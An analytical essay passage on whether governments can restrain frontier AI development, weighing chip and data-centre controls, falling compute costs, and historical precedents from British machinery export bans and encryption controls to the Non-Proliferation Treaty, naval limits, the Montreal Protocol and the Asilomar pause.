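*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) appeared nine months before the Mechanize essay, but many of its criticisms apply to that essay. Fisher and Severini argue that confident predictions of transformative AI rest on assumptions that knowledge of computers cannot settle. Forecasters have to assume that intelligence does not require biology, that long stretches of history are a reliable guide to the future, and that innovation will keep accelerating instead of running into bottlenecks. As evidence for bottlenecks, they cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

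Recent progress has weakened some of the doubts they reported. They cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI trained on human behaviour would not perform better than humans. Genewein and colleagues list among AI's recent achievements a proof that solutions to one version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down within a finite time. This progress supports only the determinist's claim about invention, because it does not show that every country must deploy what AI can do.

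Fisher and Severini also argue that belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling. They think that if AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, does become inevitable, it will largely be because "enough powerful competitors" believed it was. In a stag hunt, a country that is sure its rival will race has no reason to hold back. Dotson (2015) had earlier described the belief that technologies are unavoidable as an obstacle to democratic control, because citizens rarely organise against something they think nobody can change.

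Drago suspects that Mechanize promotes the idea that the outcome is fixed because few people can advance frontier AI, and an engineer who believes the idea may feel less guilty about helping. He asks why a company would need to recruit anyone to bring about something inevitable. Barnett and colleagues have a consistent answer, which is that good engineers could make automation arrive sooner. But then engineers who refuse could make it arrive later, and so could a law that applied to all of them. Keller argues that people who speed up a dangerous transition are responsible for the time they take away from everyone else.

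### Chips and data centres

Khodjaev's claim that power over AI lies in chips, data centres and energy is another kind of determinism, in which physical infrastructure limits what governments can do. But because this infrastructure is concentrated, a few governments may also be able to control parts of it. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about half of the world's semiconductors, according to a review of Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they use about a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

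Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single body decides and enforces. Training a frontier model needs that kind of infrastructure, but many people want the technology, and control over chips is split among the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, which would have to agree on how to use it. A trained model is a set of files, so controlling chips limits who can train a new model much more than who can copy an old one.

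Data centres can also commit a country to a path. Suppose one costs $50 billion to build and $5 billion a year to run, and brings in $12 billion a year in revenue. Ignoring wear and tear, investors get $7 billion a year, a return of 14%. If a new safety rule would cut revenue to $7 billion, the return would be only 4%, and investors would probably not build it. But if the data centre already exists, they will keep running it, because $7 billion still more than covers the running costs. A rule that would probably have prevented the investment a year earlier now only makes it less profitable, and the owners, having already spent $50 billion, have a strong reason to lobby against it.

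But owners cannot move a data centre abroad once it is built, so Lindblom's argument that governments must please investors applies much more to planned data centres than to existing ones. Unlike a city built around cars, AI chips also become outdated within several years, so companies soon have to decide whether to invest again, and governments get another chance to influence them.

The advantage that chips give governments shrinks over time for any particular capability. Genewein and colleagues estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together with cheaper hardware, this would cut the cost of matching a given model about 4.5-fold a year. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $11 million in three years and little more than $500,000 in five. After about 18 months, inspectors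 who monitored only runs costing more than $100 million would miss new runs that produced the same capability. Banks, hospitals and power companies would have those 18 months to prepare for many more people being able to afford it.

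## What past attempts to restrain technologies show

Determinists and their critics both appeal to history, and each can find cases that support their view. We can compare cases more fairly by asking the same questions about each one: how large an advantage people gave up, whether they had a substitute, whether others could see a breach, how many governments or companies had to comply, and how long the restraint lasted. A restraint can be a treaty, a law or a shared taboo.

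### Machinery and encryption

In 1774 Britain banned the export of machines for making cotton and linen cloth, and it later extended the ban to other machinery. It already forbade skilled workers to take their trades abroad. Foreign manufacturers badly wanted the machines, because hand spinners could not match the price of machine-spun yarn. Customs officers could search ships for machines, but they could not detect designs that a passenger had memorized. Samuel Slater, who had helped run an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 and had water-powered spinning machines working in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Britain let skilled workers emigrate from 1824 and dropped the ban on machinery in 1843.

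Barnett and colleagues reasonably cite the ban as a failure, since cotton industries grew up across Europe and in the United States while it was in force. The ban may still have caused some delay. Slater's machines started running about 19 years after Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill in England. But Americans also lacked capital and trained mechanics, so nobody can say how much of that gap the law caused.

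The United States had a similar problem with encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes how US controls on encryption rose and fell. In the 1970s, academics with government grants invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secrets without first agreeing on a key in private. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to end the grants. It then used arms-export rules to limit the technology's spread. In 1979 it also began consulting universities, which accepted a limited security review of their research. Vermeer credits this agreement with the early success of the controls.

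The agreement collapsed once banks, hospitals and online shops needed encryption too. In the 1990s American companies could generally export only products with keys of about 40 bits, which have roughly 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student broke one such key in eight days with about 120 computers. A 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many possible values, far too many for any computer to try. Foreign customers could buy products that strong from other countries, and they could also get American ones because the export rules covered software on a disk but not in a book. MIT Press printed the source code of an encryption program called PGP, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a newer edition into a computer.

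The government abandoned most of its encryption controls by 2000. By Vermeer's count, they had lasted about two decades. Barnett and colleagues describe an effort that collapsed within five years, but their description fits only the last phase. Vermeer thinks the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, though not among the determined users who worried the NSA most. The controls also harmed people who obeyed them. Companies built weak "export-grade" options into their products, and researchers were still finding security holes linked to these options in 2023.

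### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for nuclear control to the United Nations. An international body would control the raw materials for nuclear weapons and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was running. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

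*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews explanations for the failure, including Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz covers, emphasise that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that proposals to concentrate advanced AI research in an international monopoly face some of the same obstacles.

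The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required less of the strongest states than of others. The five countries that had already tested a nuclear bomb kept their weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The others promised not to acquire any, accepted inspections and received help with nuclear power. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this deal became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop anyone else from acquiring nuclear weapons.

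In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that by the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". Nine have them now, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), and South Africa built a few and dismantled them. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas reports in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

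Kennedy's forecast is a poor measure of what the treaty achieved. He was seeking a ban on nuclear tests at the time, which gave him a reason to stress the danger, and some countries would have decided against the bomb without the treaty. Sweden was able to build one by the late 1950s. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, explains that its leaders came to fear that a small arsenal would draw the country into a war instead of deterring one, and that it would take money from the welfare state. Public opinion also turned against the bomb, and Sweden formally gave up the programme in 1968. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, which was a partial substitute for having their own nuclear weapons.

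The Non-Proliferation Treaty has done much less to restrain the countries that kept their nuclear weapons. SIPRI estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, and that Russia and the United States held about 83% of those available for use. The total is far below the peak of around 70,000 in the 1980s, but SIPRI expects it to start rising again. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February without a successor. In May, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row.

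*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which compares agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, concludes that inspections were crucial to the ones that worked. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for almost two decades. Other governments understood the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, so the convention looked like a success for most of that time. Inspections can also fail, as they did in the 1980s when nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme.

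### Battleships

In November 1921, the American secretary of state opened a naval conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 of his country's largest warships, some of them still under construction. Three months later, five countries signed a treaty that limited the total tonnage of their battleships to 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the five countries agreed to build almost none for ten years.

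Battleships were the main measure of naval power when the Washington Naval Treaty was signed in 1922, so a country that built more of them stood to gain a large advantage. But only five navies had to agree, and all of them faced huge bills. Battleships also took years to build, in shipyards that foreign diplomats could find, so a serious breach could be caught without inspectors. Smaller cheating was easier, and Japan and Italy both built cruisers that were heavier than they admitted.

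Much of the naval rivalry moved to ships that the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited less strictly. Navies competed in heavy cruisers, and the United States and Japan turned unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, which proved more important than battleships in the Second World War. Japan, which resented its lower limit, announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Within a year Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. The *Yamato* took four years to finish, so Japan's rivals had time to respond. A government that caught a rival secretly training an AI model might have only months to respond.

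### The ozone layer and human cloning

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful agreement of this kind. It first required countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Later amendments required a complete phase-out by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and countries have eliminated about 99% of the substances that the original treaty and its early amendments covered.

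*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this success to a clear scientific consensus, the existence of alternatives, and money and technology for developing countries. But the alternatives existed partly because of the rules. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986, when it seemed likely again. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so the company could support a ban without endangering its business.

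Scientists can detect breaches of the Montreal Protocol by measuring the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. The increase took about six years to notice, but that delay was tolerable because ozone loss builds up slowly.

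No effective treaty restricts human cloning. After Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people, but the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Vermeer considers this a failure of international governance and attributes it to disagreement about ethics. Yet as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person. Medical norms and the risk of prison under national laws discourage doctors from trying, and very few patients want it. The low odds of success are another deterrent. When Chinese scientists first cloned monkeys by Dolly's method, they implanted 79 embryos to get two healthy babies.

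A related taboo, against creating babies with edited genes, did not hold. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first such babies and later received a three-year prison sentence. Vermeer notes that other researchers had known about the work and did not stop it. Editing embryos was much easier than cloning, and one determined person was enough to break the taboo.

### Does a large advantage defeat restraint?

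The table compares the six main cases. The entries on how large the advantage was are rough judgements, and hindsight affects them.

| Restraint | Advantage given up | Substitute | Could others see a breach? | Who had to comply | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British ban on machinery exports | Large | Poor | Machines yes, knowledge no | Every exporter and skilled worker | 69 years, with serious leaks after 16 |
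| US encryption controls | Large | Foreign products | Rarely | Every software exporter | About 20 years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Very large for some states | Allies with nuclear weapons | Usually, through inspections | Almost every state | Since 1970, though a few more states built bombs |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Large | Cruisers and aircraft carriers | Mostly | Five navies | Almost 15 years |
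| Montreal Protocol | Modest | Yes, after some research | Yes, after a few years | A few large producers, then every state | Since 1989 |
| Bans on human cloning | Small | Other fertility treatment | With difficulty | Every capable laboratory | About 30 years |

According to Barnett and colleagues, restraint fails when a technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage that nothing else can provide. The table partly supports this claim. The restraints that held best required the least sacrifice, and none of the six cases shows everyone who could have had a large, irreplaceable advantage giving it up for good.

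But in the two clear failures, Britain and the United States were also trying to contain knowledge, which people can carry in their heads or print in a book. Nuclear weapons offer a greater military advantage than encryption does, yet restraint on them has lasted more than twice as long, probably because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make and possible to trace. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of a large advantage from the effect of easy copying.

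The claim also depends on what counts as failure. If restraint fails once one more country obtains the technology, nuclear restraint failed in 1949. A government deciding whether to attempt restraint would care more about how many countries obtained the technology and how much later. By that standard, the treaties on nuclear weapons and battleships achieved a good deal, despite the large advantage these weapons offered. The history therefore supports a weaker claim, that a large, irreplaceable advantage makes complete and permanent restraint unlikely. It does not rule out decades of partial restraint, especially when the technology requires a scarce physical input.

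### Technologies that people could have used and did not

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for stronger counterexamples. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three technologies that seemed very valuable but that people avoided or adopted slowly. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises the results.

The largest temptation was geoengineering, here meaning the release of reflective particles high in the atmosphere to cool the Earth. Korzekwa estimates it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost $1 billion to $10 billion. No country has deployed it, and opposition has blocked even small experiments. In 2021, Harvard researchers planned to test a balloon in northern Sweden without releasing any particles. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami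 people, objected, and the flight never took place.

Korzekwa's main doubt about all three cases is who would receive the benefit. A cooler planet helps everybody, so no single country would receive the full trillions of dollars. This is a weaker explanation for geoengineering than it seems, because a country that received just 2% of a $1 trillion benefit would gain $20 billion a year, twice the highest estimate of the cost. Governments probably also hold back because they fear retaliation or blame for droughts elsewhere, and because warming has not yet become costly enough to make them desperate. If that last reason is right, the restraint has not yet faced its hardest test.

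Nuclear power is a longer-running case. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that in 1973 American officials expected it to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. It has supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. Plants had been getting cheaper to build as engineers gained experience, but from around 1970 regulation and public opposition raised costs and left engineers with fewer plants to learn from. Restricting the use of nuclear power therefore slowed its development too, although the restriction was affordable because coal and gas could supply electricity instead.

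The third case is the human challenge trial, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Korzekwa thinks such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives, but no company ran one in time. Korzekwa suggests that regulators and ethics boards lean towards refusal because they are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good. That bias would be useful for a dangerous technology, and a legislature could create it deliberately.

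These cases show that people sometimes resist a very valuable technology for decades, but they don't show how often. AI Impacts chose them because people had resisted, so the sample excludes technologies that nobody managed to resist. AI Impacts also argues in an essay that stopping a technology from being invented is much easier than stopping an existing one from spreading. Geoengineering fits that argument, and so do the failures of Britain and the NSA, which both tried to contain something that already worked. The essay also argues that most of the historical evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years.

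### What the record leaves out

Maas has made the largest collection of cases in which a technology was delayed, restrained or abandoned. In a forum comment posted as MMMaas, he said it had about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more analysis. *Paths Untaken* describes some of them. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and nobody built it. The Soviet Union cancelled an early version of the internet. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for generations because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

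Maas argues that historians undercount restraint. They write much more about weapons that armies used than about weapons that committees rejected. People also tend to assume afterwards that a rejected technology could never have worked. Suppose governments considered 200 technologies, built 100 and abandoned 100. If historians know about 90 of those they built but only 20 of those they abandoned, restraint will seem to have occurred in 18% of cases (20 out of 110) instead of 50%.

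But a list of abandoned technologies can also exaggerate restraint. If 80 of the 100 abandoned technologies would not have worked or were not worth the money, governments gave up only 20 that were worth having and built 100. The true rate would then be 17%, almost exactly the same as the rate from the incomplete record. Maas's examples show how hard it is to judge motives. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to the belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but petrol cars also had a much longer range. Teller's bomb would have been of little use to a country that already had thousands of smaller bombs.

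Many of the 160 cases also concern a single country. France's decision to drop its hovertrain is weak evidence of whether rivals can jointly restrain themselves, which is the harder problem for AI. Maas accepts that AI lacks several features that helped in the past, such as a long, expensive development period with nothing to sell.

Vermeer's RAND report covers nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four because influential people were already proposing to govern AI like one or another of them, and because they differed enough to offer varied lessons. The report is therefore useful for judging those proposals, but four deliberately varied cases cannot show how often governance succeeds. Vermeer also defines failure as a bad outcome that follows a breach of existing controls, so the Baruch Plan, which never took effect, does not count as a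 failure.

Hatz's review covers 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. The search excluded works that criticise the comparison without examining a nuclear case in enough depth, so the review cannot establish whether the comparison is sound. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, since learning why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also a lesson.

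Harrison looked for protest movements that had influenced a technology and estimated how much each one mattered. Harrison estimates that protest made Sweden 1 to 15 percentage points more likely to stop pursuing nuclear weapons. Harrison, who has taken part in protests about AI, acknowledges spending only a few hours on each case, and the wide range reflects that.

### Where AI fits

Vermeer asks four questions about each technology: whether it creates serious security or safety risks, whether it has both civilian and military uses, whether it is hard to develop, and whether it depends on physical things that someone can control. Of the four technologies, only nuclear technology meets all four criteria. Encryption meets only the first two. Frontier AI resembles nuclear technology while a company is training a model, and encryption once the model exists.

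According to Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a handful can run it afterwards. (He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) The weights of the largest openly published models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an inexpensive drive. A developer who deleted a dangerous model could not prove to another government that no copy remained. In this respect AI is harder to restrain than Britain's machines were, because anyone can copy a file, whereas Slater needed years of training and skilled helpers to copy a mill.

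Restraint on AI training has more in common with the nuclear and naval treaties, because inspectors could concentrate on a few chip factories and large data centres. But training may be harder to identify than a battleship in a shipyard. Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI may look the same as one updating a search engine. Inspectors would therefore need to locate the chips and check what they were being used for.

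The amount of computing hardware that inspectors would have to look for also keeps shrinking. International nuclear inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and better software cannot do much to reduce that amount. Peter Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 after two years at the low rate, and about 28 at the high rate. A treaty that monitored large data centres could work for several years at the low rate, but at the high rate it would stop working soon after it was agreed unless it also restricted research.

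The comparison with the Montreal Protocol is weakest on commercial value. DuPont could replace CFCs and keep selling refrigerants, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business. Cloning is also a poor comparison, because there was little demand for it. A narrower ban might come closer to these cases, because companies could give up one dangerous capability, such as help with designing biological weapons, and lose little revenue.

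Genetic engineering is a more hopeful parallel. In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. Researchers everywhere observed the pause. The following year about 140 people, including scientists from the Soviet Union, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules for resuming the work. As with AI, the people doing the research had raised the alarm. But they were a small community, agreed on what the danger was and had little money at stake. Vermeer contrasts the 1974 pause with the March 2023 open letter on AI, which even many of its signatories ignored.

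A restraint on AI might also have to work better than any of these did. Doubling the number of nuclear power plants roughly doubles the waste, so a rule that stops half the plants prevents about half the waste. Korzekwa points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, an agreement as successful as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would fall far short, since nine countries still have nuclear weapons. If the danger instead grows with the number of systems and users, limiting AI that well would be a considerable achievement.

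Peter Barnett lists 15 developments that could make governments unable to restrain AI later. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model. He considers four reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspections. The spread of untracked chips falls in between, and he recommends that governments start tracking chips now, before deciding whether to impose a limit.
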